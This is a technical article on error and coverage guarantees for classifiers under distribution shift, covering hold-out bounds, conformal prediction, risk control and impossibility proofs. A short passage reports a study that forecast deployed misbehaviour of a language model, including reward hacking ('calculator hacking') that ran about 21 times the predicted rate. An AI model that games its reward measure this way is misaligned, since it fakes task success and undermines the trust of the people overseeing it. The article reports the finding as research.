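# Deployment guarantees under distribution shift: what holds without target data, and what unlabelled target data adds

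## What a deployment guarantee promises, and the data behind it

Machine-learning models learn from one collection of data and are then used on another. A hospital's diagnostic model, for example, may have learned from older scans of other patients, made at other hospitals on other machines. Statisticians call the difference between the two collections distribution shift, and it often makes a model less accurate in use than it was in testing. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) lists common causes in medicine, including patients of different ages and habits, a disease that has become more or less common, a new scanner, and annotators who follow different rules.

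A deployment guarantee is a stated bound on a model's errors in use, computed before or during deployment. For example, "At most 5% of this classifier's answers will be wrong" is a guarantee if it comes with the conditions under which it holds. Statistical theory provides such bounds for any model and almost any kind of data, as long as the cases in use come from the same distribution as the cases used to calculate the bound. Under distribution shift, that condition fails. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on what has shifted and what can be observed about the shift.

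Each case is a pair (x, y), an input x such as a scan and its correct label y. The source distribution P produced the labelled examples that the developers have. The target distribution Q produces the cases that the model meets in deployment. Developers keep some source examples out of training and use them only to compute the guarantee; these are the calibration data. For a classifier f, the quantity that matters is the target error,

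err_Q(f) = Pr[f(X) ≠ Y], where (X, Y) follows Q.

Calibration data give direct evidence only about err_P(f), the same probability under P.

### Two types of scan

Suppose a classifier reads scans and answers "disease" or "no disease". The scans come in two types, A and B, perhaps from two makes of machine, and the type is plain from the scan itself. The classifier errs on 2% of type A and 20% of type B. Its developers hold 1,000 labelled calibration scans, 900 of type A and 100 of type B, on which it makes 18 and 20 errors. Source error is therefore

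0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

The hospital that buys the classifier uses the two machines equally. Target error there is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The error rate has nearly tripled because the mix of scans has changed. The classifier is the same, and no single scan has become harder to read.

In two worse variants, the hospital can't work out the new error rate from the 1,000 calibration scans. In the first, it also owns a third machine, whose type C scans don't appear in the calibration data. In the second, it changes the definition of disease on type B scans to include some findings previously considered harmless, so some correct answers change even though the scans look the same.

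The mix of machines does change in practice, although the round numbers are artificial. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used a public collection of chest X-rays, 40% from one scanner and 60% from another, and mammograms from six scanners. They produced shifts by varying each scanner's share.

### Bounds on error and on coverage

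An error guarantee usually has two numbers, a bound α and a failure probability δ. The failure probability is needed because a calibration sample may happen to include unusually few hard scans. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration data, the error is at most α. The confidence level is 1 − δ. For 38 errors in 1,000 scans and δ = 0.05, a standard binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 5%. The developers can correctly state with 95% confidence that source error is at most 5%, even though the error at the hospital will be 11%.

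Many guarantees concern a prediction set instead, a set of labels that the model returns in place of a single answer. For an easy scan the set might be {disease}, for a hard one {disease, no disease}. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, and its target level is 1 − α. If Γ(x) is the set for input x, the requirement is

Pr[Y ∈ Γ(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

Conformal prediction, the best-known way to build such sets, uses the calibration data to decide how plausible a label must be to enter the set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) states that with n calibration examples and no ties between scores, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 scans and a target of 98%, coverage is between 98% and 98.1% however bad the underlying model is, though a bad model produces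 larger sets. The result applies to a new case "from the same distribution" as the calibration data.

This coverage is an average over cases, so 98% could consist of 99% on type A and 89% on type B. In the hospital's half-and-half mix, the same sets would cover only 94%, and the miss rate would rise from 2% to 6%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) uses a similar two-group case to explain why ordinary conformal sets fail when the groups' shares change.

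Coverage also averages over possible calibration samples. Any one sample gives sets whose true coverage is a little above or below the average. By the formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues' book, the standard deviation for 1,000 scans and a 98% target is about 0.4 percentage points. Developers who want assurance about the one sample they have can aim slightly higher than 98% and obtain a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that sample. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) extends guarantees of this form from coverage to other measures of loss. As the paper notes, the data that trained the model may come from anywhere, because only the calibration and test data have to share a distribution.

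"Share a distribution" can mean two things in this theory. Examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if each is drawn independently from the same distribution. They are exchangeable, a weaker condition, if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Scans drawn at random from one archive without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, since each draw changes what is left. Exchangeability is enough for average coverage, but the version with δ generally needs i.i.d. data. The calibration scans and the hospital's scans together satisfy neither condition. Scan number 1,001 is of type B with probability 50% and each earlier scan with probability 10%, so reordering them changes the joint distribution.

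Guarantees of this kind are distribution-free, meaning they hold whatever the common distribution is, provided there is one. They can also be trivial, meaning any predictor could meet them. For example, a set of every label always contains the true one, and every classifier has an error of at most 100%. The practical question under shift is whether a non-trivial guarantee is available.

### Guarantees and forecasts

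People often have good reason to expect a model to do well but cannot bound how badly it might do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give an example from OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the share of replies that showed misbehaviour to predict the rate after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure that earns a model its reward), they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

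That was a bad forecast, and Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. But they had set no limit on their errors in advance, so the forecast broke no guarantee. A guarantee sets a limit and a probability of exceeding it. If the limit is exceeded more often than that, one of the assumptions is false. Forecasts may still be more useful than guarantees, since a good estimate can be worth more than a valid bound of 60%. But forecasts also depend on the link between test and deployment. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts test inputs that represent deployment among the minimum requirements for any inference from a safety test.

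### What can shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

To restrict a shift is usually to hold one of the conditional factors fixed.

| Kind of shift | Stays the same | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Labels given inputs | Frequencies of inputs | A hospital buys more type B machines |
| Label shift | Inputs given each label | Frequencies of labels | Pneumonia becomes three times as common, and its X-rays look as they always did |
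| Conditional shift | Possibly the inputs, but not their labels | Labels given inputs | A new grading rule turns borderline scans into cases of disease |
| Arbitrary shift | Nothing that anyone can assume | Possibly everything | A model goes to a clinic about which its developers know nothing |

Which assumption is reasonable depends partly on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) connects covariate shift with predicting effects from causes, and label shift with predicting causes from effects. Diagnosis is an example of predicting causes from effects, because diseases cause symptoms. Both assumptions can also hold at once. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of an input that fully determines the label, in which case the covariate shift assumption holds even if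 the label causes the input.

The hospital's half-and-half mix is an unusually mild covariate shift, because the example assumes that the scans within each type have the same distribution as before. Covariate shift in general also allows the scans within type B to become harder, in which case their error rate would no longer be 20%.

Type C may also be a covariate shift, if the rule that links scans to diagnoses is unchanged, but it violates a further condition, overlap, which requires every input possible under Q to be possible under P. Castro and colleagues say there are no guarantees for kinds of variation that are missing from the training data. The new definition of disease on type B is a conditional shift, which much of the literature calls concept shift. Without explicit assumptions about how annotation rules changed, Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than calibrating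 the labels or annotating the data again. Under arbitrary shift, no informative guarantee is possible without labelled examples from the target distribution.

In practice, the kind of shift isn't given, and different kinds can look alike. Suppose 10% of type A scans and 30% of type B scans show disease. The move to an even mix then raises the share of disease from 12% to 20%, and someone who tracked only how often the classifier answered "disease" might well conclude that this was a label shift. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for label shift can badly damage a model's calibration when the shift is actually a covariate shift. In their mammogram data, with 250 test exams, a detector that compared the classifier's outputs found only 25% of the changes in scanner mix. Detectors that compared image features found at least 80%, except for one built on an untrained network. Even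 a perfect detector based on image features would miss the hospital's new definition of disease, because the definition doesn't change the images.

### What anyone can observe of the target

A named shift is an assumption about the world, separate from the evidence available. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations by the data at hand: labelled source data alone, with unlabelled target inputs added, or with some labelled target examples added. The first two allow unlimited data, so whatever remains unknown in them can be learned only from a different kind of data.

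**No target data.** Before the sale, the developers have their 1,000 scans and what they know about the buyer. If they know that type B will never exceed half of the scans, and that nothing else will change, they can promise an error rate of at most 11% (leaving sampling error aside). The promise depends on this limit on the mix, which has to come from outside the data. In some applications a shift is close to certain. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) deals with power grids in which an automatic controller influences the operating conditions that a safety screen later assesses, so historical data generally differ from the data the screen is used on.

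**Unlabelled target inputs.** After a week of deployment, the hospital has thousands of scans but no confirmed diagnoses. It can now count the scan types instead of guessing the mix. Half are type B, and combining that share with the error rates from calibration gives an estimated error of 11%. This estimate still assumes that the distribution of labels given inputs has not changed, which the new scans cannot confirm. If type C is present, the hospital can measure how common it is but has no error rate for it. If the definition of disease has changed, the unlabelled scans are the same as they would have been without the change, so collecting more of them would not help.

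**Labelled target data.** If a radiologist then diagnoses a random sample of the hospital's scans, those scans can serve as calibration data from Q. All the changes above, including type C and the new definition, can be measured in the ordinary way. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model on recent labelled target data to find the inputs on which an older model is likely to fail. The power-grid method calibrates on a fresh sample from deployment, so it doesn't need to model the shift.

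The obstacle is the number of labels required. Han and colleagues give a procedure that guarantees coverage separately for each label, and a formula for the smallest sample with which it can give a nontrivial answer. With two labels, 98% coverage and 95% confidence, the formula requires 217 target scans with disease and 217 without. If 20% of the hospital's scans show disease, the radiologist would have to read more than a thousand scans to find 217 with disease, about as many as the developers had labelled originally.

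## How a distribution-free proof uses identical distribution

Target labels are expensive, so developers prefer to rely on the source scans they already have. The two standard ways to turn those scans into a guarantee are to count the classifier's errors and apply a binomial bound, and to build prediction sets by split conformal prediction. Each proof has one step that requires the new case to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and that step fails when Q differs from P.

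### Counting errors on held-out cases

The binomial bound goes back to Clopper and Pearson (1934). Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* applied it to classifiers as the "test set bound", which has a five-line proof.

1. The developers settle on a classifier f before anyone looks at the n calibration cases.
2. Each calibration case is an independent draw from P, so f errs on it with probability p = err_P(f). The number of errors, K, therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.
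3. Let F(k; n, p) be the probability of k or fewer errors in n cases, which is the sum of C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ over j = 0, …, k. Whatever p is, the chance of drawing a K so small that F(K; n, p) ≤ δ is at most δ.
4. Let U(k) be the largest p for which F(k; n, p) is at least δ. Unless the draw was that unlucky, the true p is no larger than U(K). So err_P(f) ≤ U(K) with probability at least 1 − δ.
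5. The next case also comes from P, so f errs on it with probability err_P(f), which is at most U(K).

Only line 5 of the proof depends on where the classifier is deployed. At the hospital, the next case comes from Q, and f errs on it with probability err_Q(f), which the first four lines do not bound.

The calculation is easiest when the classifier makes no errors at all. Then F(0; n, p) = (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper limit is the p that makes this equal to δ. For 299 cases and δ = 0.05,

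U(0) = 1 − 0.05^(1/299) = 0.997%.

A run of 299 cases without an error is therefore the shortest that supports an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, since 298 cases give a limit just above 1%. The same calculation applies to tests of AI models for rare harms. Langford also gives a shortcut for use without a computer, ln(1/δ)/n, which comes to 1.002% for 299 cases. The usual rule of taking the average plus or minus two standard errors fails here because it gives an interval of zero width around zero, which would imply that the classifier never errs.

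For the 38 errors in 1,000 scans, a computer has to find the limit. In practice this means looking up a quantile of a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the formula for two-sided intervals. The one-sided version needed here is the 95th percentile of Beta(39, 962), which is 4.95%. A simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality,

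K/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

gives 7.7%, because it doesn't exploit the fact that error counts vary less when errors are rare.

The true error rate at the hospital is 11%, well above both limits. An unlucky calibration sample can't explain the gap, because the sample was typical of P, with an error rate of exactly 3.8%. If the 1,000 scans had come from Q, the chance of 38 or fewer errors would have been less than one in a hundred trillion.

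A sharper analysis of the same count would not help much either. Langford describes the bound as essentially perfectly tight. Since errors come in whole numbers, the bound's true failure rate is often somewhat below δ, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the two-sided intervals are often wider than they need to be. But removing that slack would lower the limit, and the hospital's limit is already too low.

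Langford states that independent draws from one distribution are the only assumption in the tutorial that nobody can verify, and that every result depends on it. Independence can fail even without a shift, as in Langford's example of weather forecasting, where observations from neighbouring days are related. Likewise, if the 1,000 scans came from 200 patients with five scans each, the binomial calculation in line 2 would be wrong, and the limit would probably be too low even for the source hospitals.

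### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction includes a label y in the prediction set for input x if its score s(x, y) does not exceed a cutoff. The score is larger the worse y fits x, and a common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to y. "Split" refers to the separation between training data and calibration data.

The developers first compute the score of each calibration case with its true label, Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ). They then sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff q̂, where

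k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input x, the prediction set contains every label whose score is within the cutoff:

Γ(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

With 99 calibration scans and α = 0.1, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. Then the set includes every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 30%. A scan with 95% for disease gets the set {disease}, and a scan with 60% for disease and 40% for no disease gets both labels.

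The proof that these sets cover the true label 90% of the time uses only the order of the scores. Let S₁₀₀ be the score of the new scan with its true label, which nobody knows yet, and suppose no two scores are equal.

1. The set contains the true label exactly when S₁₀₀ ≤ q̂. This is the definition of the set.
2. S₁₀₀ ≤ q̂ exactly when S₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. If at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, it can't exceed the 90th of them, and if 90 or more lie below it, it must.
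3. S₁₀₀ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
4. The probability of coverage is therefore 90/100.

For general n, the coverage probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. Ties can only raise this probability. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score and the method returns every label, so the guarantee still holds but is trivial. At α = 0.1, this happens with eight or fewer calibration cases.

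Lines 1, 2 and 4 are arithmetic and hold for any 100 numbers. Only line 3 involves probability, and Angelopoulos and Bates call it "the crucial insight". If the 100 cases are exchangeable, then seeing all 100 scores in shuffled order doesn't help identify which one belongs to the new scan. Each score is equally likely to be the new scan's, so the new scan's score is equally likely to have any rank.

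The argument doesn't require the cases to be independent, the classifier to be accurate or the scores to follow any particular distribution. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) states the result for exchangeable examples and calls it "almost obvious". The developers do have to fix the score function without using the calibration scans. Otherwise the classifier may fit those scans better than new ones, and the new score will tend to rank too high.

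Line 3 is false at the hospital. In an extreme case, every type B scan scores higher than every type A scan. One source scan in ten is of type B, so the cutoff falls near the border between the types, and the sets cover nearly all of type A but only about an eighth of type B. Average coverage is exactly 90% under P, but about 55% under the hospital's even mix. The new score should rank in the top ten places 10% of the time, but at the hospital it does so about 45% of the time.

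A shift can also raise coverage. A clinic with only type A scans would get about 99% coverage from the same sets. In both places the proof no longer gives a coverage figure, and the calibration scores don't show whether coverage has risen or fallen. Weighted conformal prediction repairs line 3 by giving the ranks unequal probabilities, but this requires knowing how the inputs under Q differ from those under P.

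### Coverage for the sample actually drawn

The 90% in this proof is an average over calibration samples as well as new scans, and the variation from one sample to the next follows an exact formula. Let F_P(t) be the probability that a source case has a score of at most t. Once the developers have computed q̂, the coverage on further source cases is F_P(q̂). If the scores are continuous, each F_P(Sᵢ) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. So F_P(q̂) is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, and it follows the distribution

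Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

For 99 scans and α = 0.1, this distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration samples give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. With 1,000 scans and the same target, Angelopoulos and Bates give a typical coverage range of 88% to 92%.

This derivation needs i.i.d. scores because their sample quantiles approach the true quantiles as the sample grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their book that the sample quantiles of scores that are only exchangeable need not do this.

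Vovk notes that the result is close to Langford's bound. The probability that a calibration sample gives a miss rate above some level is a binomial tail, the same function F as in the hold-out proof. The hold-out bound applies F to the number of errors the classifier made, while the conformal method fixes the number of misses in advance and moves the cutoff to match. In the example with 99 scans, nine calibration scores lie above the cutoff. With 95% confidence, the sets miss at most about 15% of source cases, which is also the upper limit for an ordinary classifier that made 9 errors on 99 held-out cases.

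The same function determines how far above the target developers must aim to be protected against an unlucky sample. With 1,000 scans and a target of 98%, the ordinary method takes the 981st smallest score as its cutoff. Taking the 988th instead guarantees at least 98% coverage with 95% confidence, at the price of larger sets. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) describes this kind of choice as moving the cutoff until the Clopper–Pearson limit on the miss rate is at the required level. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees with both an α and a δ.)

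This extra caution accounts only for sampling error. The coverage of a cutoff q̂ at the hospital is F_Q(q̂), the same quantity computed with the target distribution of scores, but the Beta distribution describes only F_P(q̂).

### Losses other than a wrong answer

Some errors are a matter of degree. A program that outlines tumours may miss a tenth of the tumour pixels in one image and all of them in another, and a count of right and wrong answers would not distinguish the two. Risk-control methods instead bound the risk, which is the expected value of a loss that the user chooses. These methods rely on the two proofs above.

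*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) builds on the binomial kind of argument. The method takes a list of possible settings, such as different probability thresholds for reporting a finding, and tests for each one the hypothesis that the risk is above α. The p-value is small when the calibration losses are lower than would be plausible if the risk were above α. The method keeps the settings whose p-values are small enough after correcting for the number of settings tested. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it keeps has a risk of at most α.

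If the loss records only whether each prediction is right or wrong, F(K; n, α) is a valid p-value. For the hypothesis that the error rate is above 5%, 38 errors in 1,000 scans give a p-value of about 0.044. A developer who tested only this one classifier would reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. With ten settings and the simplest correction, Bonferroni, the p-value would have to be 0.005 or less. Because the paper's general-purpose formula covers any loss between 0 and 1, it gives a larger p-value for the same scans, about 0.12.

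Each of these p-values is valid for the risk under P because the calibration losses are independent draws whose mean is that risk. The hospital's error rate is above 5%, and the test rejects that hypothesis only because its data came from somewhere else. Correcting for the number of settings doesn't help, since it guards against chance findings among many tests, not against a biased sample.

Conformal risk control, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extends the argument about ranks. It has one setting, λ, and assumes that raising λ can never increase the loss, as when a higher λ adds pixels to the region marked as tumour. If B is the largest possible loss and R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases, the method picks the smallest λ for which

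(n/(n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term on the left allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. The proof compares the method's λ with the one that someone who could also see the new case's loss would choose, which is the smallest λ that brings the average loss over all n + 1 cases down to α. This second λ is no larger than the method's, so the method's loss on the new case is no higher than the loss at the second λ. Since the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at the second λ is the average over all of them, which is at most α. This is the same step as with the bag of slips, but with whole loss functions in place of scores. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

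In one of the paper's experiments, the task is to mark polyps in images of the gut while missing at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues pooled five public collections of images, calibrated on 1,000 images and checked the result on the remaining 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean share of missed pixels was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. This is good evidence that the method meets the theorem's guarantee, but the random splits make the calibration and test images exchangeable by construction. Images from a clinic that resembled only one of the five collections would not be exchangeable with the calibration images, and the experiment wasn't designed to test that case.

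The proof also requires that the loss never rise as λ increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. Two papers relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps, showing first that a falling loss keeps the chosen λ stable when a single case changes, and then that stability is enough to control the risk. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) allows more general bounded losses but adds a term of order √(log m / n) to the bound, where m is the number of candidate settings. These results widen the choice of loss, which is separate from the question of where the new case comes from.

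### Any distribution, but the same one

In symbols, the hold-out theorem is that for every distribution P,

Pr[err_P(f) ≤ U(K)] ≥ 1 − δ, where the calibration cases follow P.

P appears twice in the theorem, once in the error rate and once as the distribution the calibration cases come from. The theorem is distribution-free because it holds for every P, but P must be the same distribution in both places. If err_Q replaces err_P, the inequality no longer holds for every pair P and Q, and the two types of scan are a counterexample. In the conformal theorem, the calibration cases and the new case likewise both come from P.

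A larger calibration sample does not make up for this. Suppose the developers collect 100,000 source scans and the classifier errs on 3,800 of them. The upper limit falls from 4.95% to 3.9%, but the hospital's error rate is still 11%. The stated limit is now further from the true rate, and the larger sample makes it look more authoritative.

As the number of calibration scans n grows, the cutoff q̂ approaches the value that covers 90% of source cases, and the prediction sets' coverage at the hospital approaches the share of target cases that score below that value. In the extreme example, where type B scans always score higher than type A, the cutoff approaches the border between the two types, and coverage at the hospital falls to 50%. Coverage was about 55% with 99 calibration scans only because chance sometimes put the cutoff among the type B scores.

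More source scans would improve the 20% estimate of the error rate on type B, which comes from only 100 scans. But the hospital can use that estimate only if it also knows something about Q, such as the share of type B scans there or a limit on the total variation distance between P and Q.

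## Why arbitrary shift leaves only trivial guarantees

Suppose the developers know nothing about Q and want to state a limit on the error rate that will hold wherever the classifier is used. The only limit they can state is 100%, however many labelled source scans they have.

### A target with a single case

Let U be an upper limit that the developers compute from n calibration cases. They want it to hold with confidence 1 − δ for every source and every target:

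Pr[err_Q(f) ≤ U] ≥ 1 − δ for all P and Q, where the calibration cases follow P.

1. Choose any input x, and any label y other than the classifier's answer f(x).
2. Let Q put all its probability on the pair (x, y), so that every case in deployment is this one. The classifier always gets it wrong, so err_Q(f) = 1.
3. The guarantee has to hold for this Q too, so U must be at least 100% with probability at least 1 − δ.
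4. The calibration cases come from P, so the distribution of U is the same whatever Q is. The developers must therefore report 100% with probability at least 1 − δ even if the real target is harmless.

With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration samples must yield the bound "at most 100%". The rest may yield any bound, because the guarantee is allowed to fail that often. The argument holds for any sample size n, so more source scans would not help. The proof assumes that the classifier must answer, so a classifier that may decline to answer can avoid this result.

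In line 1, y could be a label that no radiologist would give to x, but target error can also reach 100% when every label is correct. The classifier in the running example misreads 3.8% of source scans. Let Q be the source distribution P restricted to those scans, with their labels unchanged. Target error is then 100%, even though the developers might have met any of these scans and each is only about 26 times as common under Q as under P. A clinic that used the classifier only for difficult scans would shift the distribution partway towards Q.

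### Every label in every set

The same choice of Q works against prediction sets. Suppose a method promises coverage of at least 1 − α for every P and Q. If Q puts all its probability on (x, y), coverage is simply the probability that Γ(x) contains y. This probability depends only on the calibration data, which come from P. Therefore

Pr[y ∈ Γ(x)] ≥ 1 − α for every input x and every label y.

The expected number of labels in Γ(x) is the sum of each label's probability of being included. Each probability is at least 1 − α, so with K labels the sum is at least (1 − α)K. With 10 labels and α = 0.1, the set contains at least 9 labels on average, even for an input that the model classifies correctly with high confidence. For the scans, with two labels and a coverage target of 98%, each label must be in the set at least 98% of the time, so at least 96% of sets contain both.

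This bound can't be raised, because a useless method attains it. The method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues describe in their book, returns the full set of labels with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. Its output contains the true label with probability exactly 1 − α under any Q, without using any data.

When the outcome is a number, such as the fall in a patient's blood pressure after treatment, the set is usually an interval, and its size is measured by length instead of the number of labels. If the outcome could be any real number, each number must belong to Γ(x) with probability at least 1 − α. The part of Γ(x) between 0 and L then has an expected length of at least (1 − α)L. Since L can be arbitrarily large, the expected length of the whole set is infinite.

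An infinite average could in principle come from a few enormous sets among many short ones. A further step, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use for a closely related theorem, excludes this:

1. Suppose Γ(x) has length at most a. Then it leaves out at least b of the interval from 0 to a + b.
2. On average, Γ(x) leaves out at most α(a + b) of that interval.
3. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, Γ(x) leaves out b or more with probability at most α(a + b)/b.
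4. As b grows, this limit approaches α. So the set has finite length with probability at most α.

Real blood pressure has limits, and for a bounded outcome the same argument gives an expected length of at least 1 − α times the range of possible values.

### Fixed labels, free inputs

These proofs place no restrictions on Q. Suppose the developers instead assume covariate shift, so the distribution of labels given the inputs stays fixed, but don't limit which scans the hospital might see.

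Hore and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, point out what a guarantee would then have to deliver. The target might consist of a single input x, over and over. So the sets must satisfy

Pr[Y ∈ Γ(x) | X = x] ≥ 1 − α at every input x.

Conversely, if coverage is at least 1 − α at each input, it is at least 1 − α on average over any distribution of inputs. Requiring coverage under every covariate shift is therefore equivalent to requiring it at every input.

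If the type of machine were all that mattered about a scan, the developers could meet this requirement by calibrating each type separately. For a target of 98%, the cutoff for type B would be the 99th smallest of its 100 scores, and the cutoff for type A would be the 883rd smallest of its 900. Coverage would be at least 98% on each type and so at least 98% in any mix, including the hospital's. This target requires at least 49 calibration scans of each type. With fewer, the method returns both labels for every scan of that type.

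But a scan contains far more than its type, and the developers will probably never see the same image twice. Statisticians model such inputs as continuous, so no single input has positive probability. For continuous inputs, informative sets with coverage at every input do not exist. Vovk proved this in 2012, building on a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Barber, Candès and colleagues restated the result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) and tested how far one could weaken the requirement.

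Angelopoulos and colleagues' book gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a method achieves coverage of 1 − α at every input, for every data distribution. Let P be any distribution with continuous inputs.

1. Choose any input x and any label y. Let P′ be the distribution that produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws a case from P.
2. Under P, the input x has probability zero. So under P′, whenever x turns up, its label is y.
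3. The method works for every distribution, including P′. Coverage at x then means that Γ(x) contains y with probability at least 1 − α when the data come from P′.
4. A sample of n cases from P′ includes the added pair with probability at most nε. Otherwise it is an ordinary sample from P. So when the data come from P, Γ(x) contains y with probability at least 1 − α − nε.
5. Since ε can be as small as one likes, this probability is at least 1 − α.

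With 1,000 scans and an ε of one in a million, nε is 0.1%. A method with 98% coverage at every scan must then include each label at least 97.9% of the time, and this minimum approaches 98% as ε shrinks. The method therefore gives the same useless set as under arbitrary shift.

The developers fail in this proof because they can't tell P from P′, even though no label changes between source and target. Barber and colleagues explain that the true relation between inputs and labels might jump at x, and a finite sample can't rule out the jump unless someone assumes that the relation is smooth. The theorem's conclusion holds for every P with continuous inputs, so a method that protects against strange distributions returns uselessly long sets even when the data are well behaved.

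P′ also rules out nontrivial error bounds under unrestricted covariate shift. Let y be a label other than f(x), and let the target consist only of x. Under P′ the classifier's target error is 100%, yet a sample from P′ is almost always indistinguishable from one from P. A valid upper limit must therefore be 100% with probability at least 1 − δ − nε, even if the classifier has never made an error.

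### When inputs repeat

The theorem does not apply to scan types because they recur in the data. If x already has positive probability under P, adding the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability barely changes the distribution of labels at x, and line 2 of the proof fails. Vovk describes a method that exploits this by calibrating only on examples whose input is x.

A small change to the proof shows how much repetition is necessary. Suppose x makes up a share p of source cases. Instead of adding a new pair, change the label of x to y wherever it occurs. This changes the probability of any event in a sample of n cases by at most np, so

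Pr[y ∈ Γ(x)] ≥ 1 − α − np.

For type B scans, p is 0.1 and np is 100, so the right-hand side is far below zero and the inequality does not restrict the sets. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels. If all are equally likely, np is around 10⁻²⁷ for 1,000 images, and the sets are as useless as with continuous inputs. Every digital scan comes from a finite collection of possible images, but this does not help unless the calibration data contain many copies of each input that matters.

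Few applications need coverage at every input, so Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α within every group of patients that makes up at least some fixed share of the population. One crude way to meet it is to raise the overall coverage. For example, 99.8% coverage overall guarantees 98% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they are at most 2% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that for continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better than this in expected interval length. The extra coverage can require much larger sets, because the last fraction of a percent consists of the cases that fit the model's predictions worst.

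The requirement is demanding because it covers every group, including groups nobody would think to define. If developers list the groups beforehand, as with scan types, they can calibrate within each one. Lei and Wasserman do this by dividing the inputs into small regions, each large enough to contain multiple observations.

For collections between a short list and all possible groups, the answer depends on how rich the collection is. Barber and colleagues measure this by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the groups can split in every possible way. For example, "patients like this one" could be defined as a ball, meaning all inputs within some distance of a given one. With d measurements per patient, the collection of all balls has VC dimension d + 1. If the dimension reaches 2n + 2, the crude method is again essentially the best available, at least among methods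 that work for all exchangeable data. With n = 1,000 examples the threshold is 2,002, and balls of 50-by-50-pixel images exceed it because each image has 2,500 measurements. If the dimension is well below n and the groups are not too small, informative sets are possible.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that achieves exact coverage under every covariate shift in a class the user specifies in advance, provided the class has a finite number of parameters.

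### Unlabelled target scans

Unlabelled target scans cannot reveal a change in the labels given the inputs. Han and colleagues prove the consequence for prediction sets by constructing two targets that cannot be told apart without target labels but require different sets.

For example, suppose 20% of the hospital's scans show disease under the old definition, and a cutoff of 0.6 on the score for "disease" covers 98% of them. Another 5% of scans show only minor findings, all of which count as disease under the new definition but not the old one. The classifier gives disease a probability of at most 10% on these scans, so their score for "disease" is at least 0.9.

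The scans and the source data are the same under both definitions, so any method that works without target labels must return the same sets under both (or, if it uses random numbers, sets with the same distribution). Han and colleagues require the method to cover each label separately, so here it must cover 98% of the scans that show disease.

Under the new definition, 25% of all scans show disease, and one in five of those has only minor findings. The method may miss up to 2% of the diseased scans. Even if all its misses are scans with minor findings, they make up at most a tenth of such scans, so the method must put "disease" in the set for at least 90% of them.

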